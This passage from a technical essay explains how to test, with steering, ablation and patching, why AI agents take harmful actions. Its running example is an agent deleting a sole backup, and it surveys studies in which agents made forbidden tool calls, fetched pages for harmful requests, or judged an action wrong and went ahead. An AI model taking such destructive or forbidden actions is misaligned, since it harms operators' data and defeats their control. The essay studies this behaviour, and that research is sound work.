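The dose should also have an upper limit. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) steers agents with the largest dose that keeps the probabilities of the next token close to their unsteered values. At the decision itself, this rule would exclude the effect being tested, since changing the action means changing those probabilities. The experimenter could instead apply the rule to unrelated prompts, to find the dose at which the model's general behaviour begins to shift. It is best to fix the doses before looking at the test sessions, as Li and Li did for three of their models. Chen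 and colleagues tested doses from −2 to 2 times a reference size, which shows whether the effect grows steadily with the dose and reverses with its sign.

### Cutting a transcript and continuing it many times

A recorded session contains only one outcome of the decision. Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so an agent that deleted the folder once might have asked the operator on another try. To measure how likely each action was, the experimenter cuts the transcript just before the action and has the model continue from there many times. Anthropic did this with real sessions in which Claude had taken destructive actions while Anthropic staff were using Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The researchers sampled the new continuations from Claude Mythos Preview, with and without steering.

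Unsteered continuations are essential because the experimenter picked these transcripts for having gone wrong, and some of the harmful actions in them will have been unlucky draws. If the agent deletes the folder in 60% of unsteered continuations, a 60% rate under steering is no improvement, even though the original session ended in deletion. The number of continuations also matters. With 100 continuations and a true rate of 50%, chance alone often moves the measured rate by five percentage points and sometimes by ten. Running more continuations of one transcript improves the estimate for that decision but not for others, so the uncertainty of an average effect should be calculated from the variation between transcripts.

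The experimenter must also decide where to cut the recorded run and when to stop the continuation. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) intervened separately at every step but the last in 1,864 recorded agent runs and let each continuation run to the end, producing about 82,000 continuations. The agents' uncertainty helped to identify runs that would fail, but no single signal reliably located the step at which an intervention would help. In the backup example, it would be sensible to cut once before the command and once before the reasoning that led to it. Stopping as soon as the agent writes a command is safe and takes little computation. Running the continuation to the end on a disposable copy of the server would also catch an agent that asks a question, gets no answer and deletes the folder anyway.

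### Measuring the outcome

The action margin is the most sensitive measure. For a harmful action *a* and a list of alternatives *b*, Chen and colleagues define it as

*m* = *ℓ*(*a*) − log Σ exp *ℓ*(*b*)

where *ℓ* is the average log-probability per token of the text of an action, and the sum runs over the alternatives. Averaging prevents a long command from scoring badly merely because of its length, but it also makes shifts look small. If steering lowers the average by 0.1 on a command of ten tokens, it lowers the total log-probability by 1.

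A margin can change a lot without changing the action. If the margin uses total log-probabilities and the list covers everything the agent might do, the chance of deletion is 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)), where *m* is the margin. A shift of 2 therefore changes that chance much more when the margin starts near zero than when it starts far from zero.

| Margin before and after | Chance of deletion before and after | Most likely action afterwards |
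|---|---|---|
| 8 → 6 | 99.97% → 99.75% | Deletion |
| 3 → 1 | 95% → 73% | Deletion |
| 1 → −1 | 73% → 27% | An alternative |

In the first row, 100 continuations before and 100 after would probably all end in deletion. In the second row, sampling would detect the change, but an agent that always takes its most likely action would still delete the folder every time. Patching studies often express the shift in the margin as a share of the distance between the two runs. If the margin is 3 in the backup session, −1 in the donor session and 1 after patching, the patch has moved the margin half the distance without changing the preferred action. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures for exploring a model and accept all-or-nothing measures for confirming a result. They also warn that an intervention that damages the model can reduce the margin by making the options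 more equally likely, so the experimenter should check each action's score separately.

The margin also covers only the actions on the list. A steered agent might move the folder or empty the files inside it, and only sampled continuations would show this. The rate of sampled actions is the measure that matters in practice, and it is more useful alongside a record of what the agent did instead. Li and Li looked at 87 cases in which Qwen3-8B called a tool when it should have said it could not answer. Steering stopped 52 of the calls, but in 14 of those cases the model switched to another wrong action.

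Refusals need to be counted separately from actions, because an agent can refuse in words and still act. *Before Retrieval Begins* gave seven open-weight models harmful requests that involved fetching a web page. In a third of the cases where a model made the call to fetch the page, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn, so counting only refusals would have made these models look safer than they were. Counting only calls can also mislead, because Mistral 7B usually gave a harmful answer from memory when it did not fetch the page.

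Anthropic also measured how often the continuation contained a block of private reasoning before any action. An increase could mean that the signal made the model stop and think, even if the model did not refuse. For some vectors, Anthropic reported the rate when adding the vector minus the rate when subtracting it. This difference shows a clear contrast when adding and subtracting have opposite effects, but it hides any effect they share. Reporting the rate at each steering strength, including zero, avoids this problem.

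### Procedure for the backup

1. Fix the harm direction and the layer using other sessions, then measure the harm signal at the decision token in sessions where the folder is a duplicate, in sessions where it is the only copy, and in the session whose folder list says so.
2. Cut the recorded session just before the deletion command. Make a second cut before the reasoning that led to the command.
3. Continue each version at least 100 times without any intervention, on a disposable copy of the server. Record the action margin and the rates of deletion, of asking the operator, of refusal and of pausing to think.
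4. Steer at the decision token with doses that raise the signal from 2 to 3, to 4 and to one value beyond the ordinary range. Repeat with steering on every token from the decision onwards.
5. Set the signal to its average in duplicate sessions, then ablate it entirely, at every layer and token. Look for a rise in the action margin.
6. Patch in the state from the "only copy" session, first the whole state and then only its harm signal. Patch in the opposite direction as well, from the backup session into one where the agent holds back.
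7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 with random directions of equal size and, for the patches, with the donor that has the note beside the small folder.
8. Run the whole procedure on many recorded deletions, and report for each dose how many actions changed and what the agent did instead.

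## What a changed or unchanged action says about the agent's knowledge

Suppose an experimenter strengthens the harm signal and the agent no longer deletes the folder. The agent may have known about the harm but failed to retrieve that knowledge. The deletion could also stop if the signal had already been active but too weak to override the agent's tendency to complete the task, or if the agent had never learned about the harm at all.

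### A model of the choice

The toy calculation of the action margin can also predict how agents respond to steering. Let

*m* = *G* − *wk*

where *G* is the pull of the task, *k* is the strength of the harm signal at the decision, and *w* is the signal's effect per unit. Here *k* = 0 means the usual level in sessions where the folder is a duplicate. The chance of deletion is again 1/(1 + e^(−*m*)), the logistic function of the margin. Steering with a dose of *a* changes *k* to *k* + *a*, which lowers the margin by *wa*.

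The numbers in this example are again invented, and they use a new scale. In the reference case, *G* = 2, *w* = 2 and *k* = 1.5, so the margin is −1 and the agent deletes the folder 27% of the time.

Some evidence supports the logistic shape. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards five personas, such as a psychopath and a moral nihilist, and measured how often it answered yes-or-no questions as the persona would. They also varied how many of the persona's answers appeared in the prompt. Their formula adds a constant to the log-odds for each unit of steering, plus a separate term for the examples. Its predictions for doses left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour. This makes it reasonable to start by adding the contributions of the task and the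 harm signal. But the formula described averages over many questions better than single answers, and it failed at large doses.

### Three agents that delete the folder

The agent could delete about 85% of the time under any of the three explanations in which it has the knowledge. If the knowledge is unretrieved, the harm signal is weak. If it is under-weighted, each unit of that signal has little effect on the action. If it is outweighed, the pull from the task is unusually strong.

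| Agent | *G* | *w* | *k* | No intervention | 1.4 added to *k* | *k* set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 27% | 2% | 88% |
| Unretrieved | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 86% | 27% | 88% |
| Under-weighted | 2 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 85% | 81% | 88% |
| Outweighed | 4.7 | 2 | 1.5 | 85% | 25% | 99% |

Amplifying the signal stops most deletions in both the unretrieved and the outweighed case. The remaining deletion rates, 27% and 25%, are too close to tell apart with a few hundred continuations. The added 1.4 brings the signal up to its ordinary level in the unretrieved case and nearly doubles an already ordinary signal in the outweighed case. Amplification therefore measures *w*, the effect per unit, and identifies the under-weighted case, but it cannot distinguish unretrieved from outweighed knowledge.

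Removing the harm signal can distinguish an agent whose knowledge of the harm was outweighed from one that didn't retrieve it. In the outweighed case, the signal was lowering the margin in favor of deletion by 3, so removing it raises the deletion rate from 85% to 99%. In the unretrieved case, there was almost no signal to remove, and the rate rises only from 86% to 88%. Detecting a change that small would take several thousand continuations, so it is better to compare the margins, which rise by 3 in the outweighed case and 0.2 in the unretrieved case.

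Reading *k* directly also separates these two cases, since it is 0.1 in the unretrieved case and 1.5 in the other. Setting the signal to 1.5 instead of adding to it separates them too, because this lowers the deletion rate to 27% in the unretrieved case and changes nothing in the other two, where the signal is already 1.5.

The interventions also provide a check on the probe's reading, because dividing the rise in the margin after removal by the fall per unit added gives *k* without the probe. In the outweighed case, *k* is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5. If the probe reads 1.5 but the interventions give 0.1, the probe is probably detecting information that the choice does not depend on.

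A model can behave poorly despite a high reading for more than one reason. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on clinical cases written by physicians. A linear classifier ranked hazardous cases above benign ones with an AUC of 98%, but the model's written answers identified only 45% of the hazards. The paper describes this as a gap between what the model knows and what it does. It also reports that another direction could distinguish the hazards the model caught from those it missed, with an AUC of 81%. The model therefore represented the missed hazards differently, and in some of them it may have represented the danger less fully. As well as checking that a probe detects harm in both sessions that went wrong and sessions that went well, an experimenter should compare *k* between them.

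### From a stopped deletion to a claim about knowledge

To conclude from a stopped deletion that the agent had failed to retrieve its knowledge, an experimenter has to assume that:

- the agent already had the knowledge;
- the knowledge was not active when the agent chose;
- the added signal represented this particular harm;
- the added signal acted on the choice as the agent's own harm signal would.

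A reading of *k* and a removal test bear on whether the knowledge was active. The other assumptions need different evidence.

An injected signal can also stop an agent that never opened the configuration file (*k* = 0). If *G* and *w* are both 2, this agent deletes the folder 88% of the time without injection and 31% of the time when the experimenter adds 1.4 to the signal. These figures are almost the same as in the unretrieved case, so the experimenter cannot use injection to distinguish the two agents.

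Even if the agent did have the knowledge, injecting a harm signal is different from retrieving a fact. An agent that recalls the line in the configuration file has information about which folder is at risk, why, and what would fix the problem. A harm direction averaged over many deletions represents at most that something here is harmful, because averaging removes the details that differ between folders. If the steered agent looks for another copy of the folder and carries on compressing logs, its response is specific to the danger. If it refuses every command, the steering may have made it more cautious in general.

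*ManagerBench* had a control that separates concern about harm to people from general caution. Simhi and colleagues wrote some scenarios in which people were at risk and others in which only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture were at risk. GPT-4o gave up the business goal 44% of the time to protect people and 3% to protect objects, so its choices depended on who or what would be harmed. Claude Sonnet 4 gave it up 96% of the time for people and 87% for objects. Testing it only on the scenarios with people would have made its caution look much more specific to human harm than it was. The equivalent control for the backup is to add the harm signal in a session where the folder contains disposable temporary files.

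A stricter test is whether later computation uses the added signal according to its meaning. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to track a changing state through a sequence of moves and write down each intermediate state. They then altered the internal value of one written state without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the altered value in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match, which would not have happened if the edit had simply pushed the model towards one answer.

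A similar test for the backup would compare two commands, one that deletes a folder and one that copies it to the off-site store. If the folder is the only copy, the agent has a reason not to delete it and a reason to copy it. If steering makes deletion less likely and copying more likely, the agent is using the signal somewhat as it would use the fact that the folder is the only copy. If steering makes both less likely, the signal is probably just making the agent less likely to act at all.

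### Whether the added signal acts like the agent's own

Steering can produce the right behaviour without recreating the state that normally leads to it. Shih and colleagues also studied function vectors, which are directions averaged from a model's activity on prompts that demonstrate a task. They used one to make a Qwen model put verbs into the past tense and another to make a Llama model translate English into Spanish. As a reference, they patched in the states from a prompt with correct examples, at the chosen layer and every later one. The function vectors achieved 54% and 82% of that effect, respectively, but they were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural change at that layer. At the natural length, they achieved less than 2%, and patching in the natural state at that layer alone did no better.

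Shih and colleagues chose one setting per model in which steering worked well, so the result is not an estimate of how common the problem is. It still shows why an effect that appears only under very strong steering is weak evidence about how ordinary knowledge of the harm would affect an agent's actions.

The direction can also act through a part of the network that normally has no influence on the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching part of a state can activate a usually dormant pathway, making the model behave as if a feature had changed. Wu and colleagues have disputed this explanation for one of the cases. If steering activates such a pathway, it could stop the deletion even if the agent's own harm signal never could.

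Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose patching the whole state as a reference for what the network itself produces. They prove that if a state is split into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of patching the parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. Suppose patching in the whole state from the "only copy" session lowers the margin by 1, and patching in only its harm signal lowers the margin by 3. The rest of the state must then raise the margin by about 2. The harm direction can lower the margin by 3 in isolation, but the model's own state lowers it by 1.

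This kind of excess is common when researchers train a direction to have a large effect. On CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate concepts inside models, one such method typically scored two to three times as high as patching the whole state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the model's total effect, most of the excess disappeared. A difference of means does not have this problem because it is calculated without using the effect on the output. But the problem would return if researchers chose the direction and layer that stopped the most deletions.

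### What an unchanged action leaves open

In the under-weighted case, adding 1.4 to the signal lowers the deletion rate only from 85% to 81%. But a real agent that keeps deleting the folder after the intervention did not necessarily under-weight the harm. The intervention may have failed to strengthen the signal in a form that later layers can use.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) distinguishes two reasons steering can fail. The concept may not yet be in the residual stream at the chosen layer, in which case no steering method will work there. Or it may be present in a form that a single direction does not capture. For five families of facts in Gemma 2 2B, a nonlinear readout at a middle layer scored above 0.7 while a linear one scored 0, and steering there had no effect. So even if a nonlinear probe detects harm, adding a direction may not strengthen the harm signal.

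Removing a signal can also fail, because several features may carry the same information and removing one leaves the others in place. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of personas, avoids ablating single sparse autoencoder features for this reason. Removal is also less informative when the behaviour was already absent. *The Pain Axis* (2026) cautions that this limits its null result after removing a pain direction, because the models expressed no distress on neutral prompts before the removal. For the same reason, removing the harm signal is more informative in sessions where the agent holds back about half the time than in sessions where it nearly always deletes the folder.

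An intervention just before an action may also leave it unchanged because the agent has already settled on it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model, in a grid where it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. In the typical decision, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning.

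Okcu and colleagues also edited the activations at the last twelve reasoning tokens. Adding a direction associated with another move produced that move 3.6% of the time, the same rate as a random direction of the same size. Copying in those tokens' entire state from another decision worked 21% of the time at the best layer. Replacing the written reasoning with reasoning from a different decision had a much larger effect. The model then gave that decision's move a probability of 60–67% and its own original move 13–17%.

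The researchers say that their weak results do not rule out that the model uses the represented information. Their choice of tokens is another reason for caution, because they picked tokens where the activations revealed how decided the model was, which is different from which move it preferred.

A positive control makes an unchanged action easier to interpret. At the same token and layer, the experimenter can add a direction that represents the action itself, such as the difference between the agent's average internal state before it asks the operator and before it deletes a folder. If this direction changes the action and the harm direction does not, the token and layer were suitable for steering, and either the harm direction is flawed or it is only weakly connected to the choice. Chen and colleagues included such a control when they found that judgement directions had little effect on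 tool choice.

### Questions about what the agent knew

Questioning an agent separately can establish that it had the knowledge. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gave models performance targets they could meet by breaking rules, then asked each model to judge its own runs. Qwen 3.6 Max Preview recognised 22 of its 23 bad runs as unethical, GPT-5.5 recognised 14 of 17, and Llama 4 Maverick recognised 8 of 12. The models were therefore able to recognise the problem in most of these runs, but the question also acts as a reminder, so their answers do not show that the knowledge was active during the run.

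When questioning a copy of the backup agent, the experimenter should first ask an open question, such as what the folder contains, and then ask whether deleting it would cause harm. A correct answer to the open question is stronger evidence of the agent's knowledge, because that question contains fewer hints about the answer.

The agent's written reasoning cannot replace a reading of *k*. In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), agents earned points by posting memes in a simulated market. Under threat of elimination, they acknowledged harm for 53% of 92 memes, whereas models judging the same memes outside the market called 88% harmful. The gap could mean that the agents' representation of harm was less active under pressure, or that they left the harm out of their explanations.

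Another experiment suggests that what agents write can change separately from what they choose. Sakib and colleagues had three models advise a client instead of investing for themselves. The share of harmful choices in which the models mentioned harm rose by an average of 12.6 percentage points, but they also chose harmful memes more often, by 9.1 points.

### A donor that has retrieved the fact

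Questioning shows that the agent can retrieve the knowledge, and patching can test whether retrieving it would have changed the action. The donor session is a copy of the original with a neutral question added before the decision, such as "Which folders have a second copy?" The experimenter checks that the agent recalled the fact in its answer, then copies the strength of the donor session's harm signal into the original session at the decision token.

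If the agent knows about the harm but hasn't retrieved that knowledge, the patch raises the harm signal from 0.1 to about 1.5 and the deletion rate falls to 27%. If the agent has retrieved it but other considerations outweigh it, the donor run's signal is no stronger than the original, so the patch changes nothing. The question added to the donor run might also suggest that the operator cares about copies, so copying only the harm signal is safer than copying the whole state. A second donor run, with a question about folder sizes, shows how much of the change comes from asking any question.

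### Changing the incentive

A smaller reward for deletion makes any agent less likely to delete, so if the agent stops when the reward shrinks, that does not show that the reward had outweighed the harm. Lowering *G* by 2.7 brings the deletion rate to between 27% and 29% in all three cases.

It is useful to compare the agent's action in this session with its action under the ordinary incentive. Suppose the operator warned in this session that the server would crash within an hour, but gave no such warning in the reference sessions. In the outweighed case, removing the warning might lower *G* from 4.7 to 2, and the agent would then hold back as often as it does in the reference case. In the unretrieved and under-weighted cases, *G* is already 2, so there is no unusual incentive to remove.

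The experimenter has to find out which features of the session make the harmful action more likely. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) tested when agents break a rule to finish a task. Making the forbidden shortcut more useful, or the only way to succeed, increased violations more than raising the stakes or adding threats to the agent's existence. In the backup example, whether compressing logs could free enough space may matter more than whether the operator sounds desperate. An experimenter who varied only the wording of the request could wrongly conclude that incentives had little effect.

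### Deliberately outweighed harm

An agent deliberately outweighed the harm only if it compared the harm with the benefit and chose on that basis. This is a stronger claim than saying that another influence on the action was stronger than the harm signal. A strong habit of finishing tasks could also produce *G* = 4.7 without any such comparison.

One source of evidence is whether the agent's choice depends on the size of the harm. Suppose the folder also contains the only copy of the customer records, and this raises an active harm signal from 1.5 to 2.5. The deletion rate falls from 85% to 43% if the harm was outweighed, but only to 82% if it was under-weighted. If the agent has not retrieved the fact that there is no other copy, the signal may stay near 0.1 and the rate near 86%. A large drop in the deletion rate therefore counts against both under-weighting and failed retrieval.

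The choice should also depend on the size of the benefit. *ManagerBench* varied both, with harm to 5% or 15% of people and a benefit of 10% or 50%. All the models responded to the size of the harm. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Qwen models also chose the harmful option more often when the benefit was larger, as they would if they were weighing the two against each other. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly responded to the benefit, which looks more like following a rule against harming people, at least over this range.

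Even a response to both is inconclusive, because the prompt gave the percentages and a model could have learned to react to large numbers without comparing anything. *Instrumental Choices* likewise found that agents responded to incentives but found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* uses the term "deliberative misalignment", but only to describe the gap between a model's behaviour and its later judgement of that behaviour.

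Internal interventions could strengthen the case. An experimenter could first vary the prompt to find how much extra harm cancels out a given increase in benefit, and record how much that harm raises *k*. Steering *k* up by the same amount should then cancel out the same increase in benefit. If it does, the harm signal is probably part of what sets the trade-off. If the agent responds to the harm described in the prompt but not to the added signal, it may be using another representation of the harm.

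It also helps to know what the agent prefers in other decisions. Okcu and colleagues used probes to estimate the model's beliefs about the grid, and estimated its preferences from its other moves. They then calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move given those beliefs and preferences. An agent that deliberately accepts a harm for something it values more should lose little by this measure, because it is making its usual trade-off, while an agent that gives the harm less weight than usual should lose more.

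In the grid, the average loss fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 afterward, even though the probes' estimates of the model's beliefs became less certain. Reasoning made the moves more consistent with the model's estimated beliefs and preferences. The estimates were rough, though. After reasoning, the preference model predicted only 45% of new moves, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. A similar measure for deletions would need many comparable decisions.

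### If the response is not linear

These predictions all assume that each unit of *k* has the same effect. Suppose instead that the harm signal has no effect until it exceeds 2, and then lowers the margin by 3. With *G* = 2 and *k* = 1.5, the agent deletes the folder 88% of the time. Adding 1.4 to *k* lowers the rate to 27%, and setting *k* to 0 leaves it at 88%. This is almost exactly the pattern for unretrieved knowledge, but here the signal started at its ordinary level, so only measuring *k* would distinguish the two cases.

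The effect might also level off. Suppose in the outweighed case, increasing *k* beyond 1.5 has no further effect. Amplification then leaves the deletion rate at 85%, which makes the harm look under-weighted, but removing the signal still raises the rate to 99%. An experimenter who only amplified the signal would choose the wrong explanation and might retrain the agent to use a signal it was already using.

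Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, examined the effect of steering strength in theory and in eleven language models. As strength increased, the presence of the intended concept in the output mostly followed an S-shaped curve, while the probabilities of most individual tokens peaked and then fell. At very high strengths, the output no longer depended on the prompt. When the researchers steered strongly towards "evil", for example, the most likely next words included "horrifying" and "destruction". An agent that writes such words instead of a command has stopped deleting the folder, but not because it has recognised that the folder is the only copy.

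A moderate dose of harm steering could therefore make an agent ask the operator, while a larger dose makes asking less likely again. Testing a single large dose would miss that response. The experimenter should measure the margin at several doses on both sides of zero, most of them within the range that *k* covers in ordinary sessions. If the points lie on a straight line, the calculations above are a reasonable guide within that range. If they do not, a single value of *w* is misleading, and the experimenter should compare this session with reference sessions at the same values of *k*. Steering experiments on Claude, described in a later section, also found non-linear effects of dose.

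## Experiments on open-weight agents

Two studies from 2026 ran versions of this test on real models. Chen and colleagues steered three models along directions that control a safety judgement, to see whether their choice of action would change with it. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy removed a direction linked to the harmful part of a request and examined how seven models' tool calls changed. Together the studies cover both halves of the test, strengthening a signal and removing it, but neither uses a direction that clearly represents harm.

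### Actions that are possible but forbidden

Chen and colleagues set their scenarios in a simulated workspace, where the model receives a task, some facts and a set of tools. The scenarios involve code repositories, data or access rights. Policy may allow or forbid an action depending on whether someone has reviewed a change, consented to the use of their data, or approved a request. The researchers varied the policy separately from whether the tool call would work. They then concentrated on calls that would work but that policy forbids, so that if a model avoided one, expected failure could not be the reason.

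Each scenario came in two forms. One asked the model to answer ALLOW or BLOCK, and the other asked for the next action and scored the forbidden call against the alternatives. The researchers computed their directions from 180 scenarios and tested them on 60 others that involved different kinds of rules. In those 60, Qwen3-32B correctly answered BLOCK but still preferred the forbidden call 16 times, Mistral Small 24B did so 35 times, and Gemma 3 27B did so all 60 times.

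A model could represent that deleting the folder violates a policy without representing the harm, such as someone losing data. It might also treat breaking a rule as less serious than destroying a backup. The results therefore apply most directly to agents that ignore a stated restriction.

### Information at the moment of action

Chen and colleagues trained a linear probe on the judgement prompts and applied it unchanged to the action prompts to test whether the relevant information was still present when the model chose. At the last token before the action, the probe ranked forbidden cases above allowed ones with an AUC of 0.875 in Qwen, 0.840 in Gemma and 0.756 in Mistral (chance is 0.5). These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best layer in each model, selected after the results were known.

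The probe's ranking carried over better than its threshold. In a separate and easier test on Qwen, the probe at layer 48 separated the two groups perfectly, but its original threshold gave a balanced accuracy of 50%, which is chance level. Choosing a new threshold raised this to 97%. Someone who looked only at the original classifications would have concluded that the information had disappeared.

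This is evidence that these models had not lost track of the policy when they acted. It is less informative about knowledge from training, because the prompt stated the facts and the models only had to retain them.

### Judgement directions and action directions

Chen and colleagues computed two directions from gradients and added each, at the same length, to the last token of the prompt. The judgement direction, computed from the judgement margin, changes the verdict a model gives when asked about an action. The action direction, computed from the action margin, changes which action the model prefers.

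In the table, positive numbers mean a shift towards BLOCK or away from the forbidden action. The last column compares the sizes of the two effects on action and ignores their signs.

| Model and layer | Judgement direction: effect on verdict | Judgement direction: effect on action | Action direction: effect on action | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, layer 32 | 0.88 | 0.0020 | 0.0951 | 2.1% |
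| Gemma 3 27B, layer 32 | 42.7 | −0.0017 | 0.0457 | 3.6% |
| Mistral Small 24B, layer 24 | 6.5 | 0.0007 | 0.0641 | 1.0% |

The effects on action are averages per token. Over a 20-token call, the action direction in Qwen would shift the total log-score by roughly 1.9, which could reverse a close choice, while the judgement direction would shift it by about 0.04. Gemma has the highest ratio, but its judgement direction shifted the score slightly toward the forbidden action. The ratio stayed below 11% at every dose the researchers tried.

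The ratios are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers derived the action direction from the same outcome they used to test it. That direction moves the action margin fastest in the training scenarios, so almost any other would look weak beside it. It serves best as a positive control. The better evidence is that the judgement direction's own effects on action are close to zero and change sign from layer to layer.

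The action direction does not represent harm either. In Gemma, the action direction at layer 32 reduced the model's preference for the forbidden action, but adding it to the judgement prompts moved the verdict towards ALLOW in all 60 scenarios, by 4.4 on average. A stronger representation of harm would be unlikely to make a model more willing to approve the action. In Mistral, the action direction moved the verdict towards BLOCK at most layers, and in Qwen it had little effect on the verdict.

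The judgement result favours a general disconnection between Qwen's verdicts and its actions over under-weighting in particular decisions. Telling the two apart requires a comparison with similar decisions, which the study includes. The judgement direction shifted the action margin by 0.0017 in scenarios where Qwen preferred the forbidden action despite judging it correctly, and by 0.0032 in the other scenarios. Both effects are tiny, so there is no sign that this direction made Qwen hold back in the cases where it did.

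Another representation of the policy might still affect the choice. Chen and colleagues read information with the probe but changed behaviour with the gradients, so they did not strengthen the pattern they had read in the action prompts. They also did not vary the reward for the forbidden action, which leaves open whether a strong pull towards finishing the task outweighed the policy.

### The verdict in writing

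The judgement and action prompts are separate, so a direction from one might not fit the other. To address this, Chen and colleagues put both stages into one text, with the written verdict "BLOCK" followed by a request for the final action. Steering just before the verdict shifted the model's inclination to say BLOCK by 4.2 in Qwen, 18.7 in Gemma and 6.0 in Mistral, but in all three models they could not distinguish its effect on the later action from that of a random direction of equal size. Adding an action direction later, at the request for the action, did shift the action preference.

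Fixing the word "BLOCK" in the text closes the most obvious route by which a verdict could influence an action. It may also mean that a stronger inclination to block would add little. Steering towards ALLOW also had only very small effects, which partly addresses this concern.

The researchers repeated the test by swapping natural states between the allowed and forbidden versions of each scenario. With the written verdict fixed, these swaps also left the action margin almost unchanged. But they moved the verdict by less than 0.5 on average in every model, far less than steering did, so they are a weak test of whether the verdict controls the action.

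In another version of the test, the researchers let the model's own preference between ALLOW and BLOCK determine the written verdict. In Mistral, 10 of the 120 swaps flipped the verdict, and in those cases the action margin moved by 0.135 towards the preference in the session that supplied the state. The margin hardly moved when the verdict stayed the same. The verdict flipped only once in Qwen and never in Gemma.

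The written verdict probably caused most of the change in Mistral. Writing "BLOCK" instead of "ALLOW" into the prompt shifted the action margin by 0.152 in Mistral, 0.132 in Qwen and 0.099 in Gemma. So these models respond to a verdict they can read, but very little to the internal state that produced it. An agent about to delete the backup might be more likely to stop if its software made it write a verdict before each command. However, the word "BLOCK" may work as an order rather than as a reminder of harm.

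*SEAM* (2026) examines agents that operate a computer through its screens, in tasks where the harm becomes clear only from combining facts on different pages. For example, one agent confirmed an MRI scan for a patient with a pacemaker. In 98.8% of harmful runs without step-by-step reasoning, the agents never mentioned the crucial fact, which is consistent with failing to retrieve the knowledge or failing to connect two facts. With reasoning, one DeepSeek model wrote the conflict down in 81–87% of its harmful runs and went ahead anyway, which is consistent with giving the knowledge too little weight or with other considerations outweighing it. The same kind of failure can therefore have a different explanation depending on whether the model reasons first, and Chen and colleagues scored actions without any reasoning before them.

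### How much control the verdict and the action share

A single average direction could miss other ways of controlling a verdict, so Chen and colleagues collected the gradients from many training scenarios and found the 16 directions that best summarised them. All combinations of those directions form a control subspace. The researchers built one for judgements and one for actions, then scored their overlap from 0% (at right angles) to 100% (identical). Two random 16-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional stream overlap by 16/5,120, or 0.31%, on average.

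The subspaces for judgement and action overlapped by 2.5% in Qwen at layer 32, 3.3% in Gemma at layer 32 and 0.9% in Mistral at layer 24. These overlaps are above chance but low. Noise is part of the reason they are low, since even subspaces built from separate halves of the same data overlapped by only 42–55%. The overlap between judgement and action is still small compared with that range.

The researchers also split each action direction into the part inside the judgement subspace and the part at right angles to it, scaled both to the same length, and steered with each. In Qwen, the outside part shifted the action margin by 0.123 and the inside part by 0.011. In Mistral, the figures were 0.024 and 0.011, so the judgement subspace there contains something that can influence the action. Gemma's layer 48 had the highest overlap, at 7.1%, but the action direction had almost no effect there,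 so geometry alone is not a reliable guide to what influences the action.

### Removing a direction before a tool call

*Before Retrieval Begins* tested models that made real tool calls, so it measured actions rather than scored preferences. Each prompt gave the model a web address and a tool for fetching the page. The models fetched the page 95–100% of the time when asked to summarise it. When they were asked to use the same page for something harmful, the rate ranged from 8% for Mistral 7B to 90% for Mistral Nemo 12B.

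To find out which part of a request made the models hold back, the researchers split 147 harmful requests into a topic (such as a controlled substance), an operation (such as explaining how to produce it) and a phrase asking for detail (such as "step by step"). They wrote eight versions of each request, covering every combination of original and neutral parts. The operation's effect is the average call rate over the four versions with a neutral operation minus the average over the four with the original one. Across the seven models, this was 84% − 65% = 19 percentage points, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the request for detail. The operation's effect varied widely between models, and was 40 points in Llama 3.2 3B and −6 in Mistral 7B.

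The requested-operation direction is the difference between the model's average states on requests with the original operation and on requests with the neutral one. The researchers used some requests to compute the direction and choose its layer, then ablated it on other requests and compared the result with ablating a random direction. The table shows the change in the call rate, in percentage points, for requests with the original operation and those with a neutral one. The last column is for a different intervention, steering towards refusal.

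| Model | Ablation, original operation | Ablation, neutral operation | Steering towards text refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | +9.5 | +0.3 | −71.4 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | +8.0 | −0.7 | inconclusive |
| Hermes 3 8B | +7.0 | +0.3 | −33.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.0 | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.7 | −0.3 | +11.9 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.5 | +4.8 | inconclusive |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −2.6 | −1.4 | inconclusive |

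In the first four models, ablating the direction led to more calls on harmful requests than the random control did, so at least part of the information these models had about the request had been reducing those calls. The effects are modest. In Granite, ablating the direction raised the call rate by 8 points, compared with 35 points for making the operation neutral. The rest of the information may lie along other directions.

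The results depended heavily on whether ablation was tested on new requests. When the researchers used the same requests to compute the direction, choose the layer and measure the effect, ablation appeared to raise Granite's call rate by 51 points and Llama 3.2 3B's by 25. On new requests, ablation did not raise Llama 3.2 3B's call rate.

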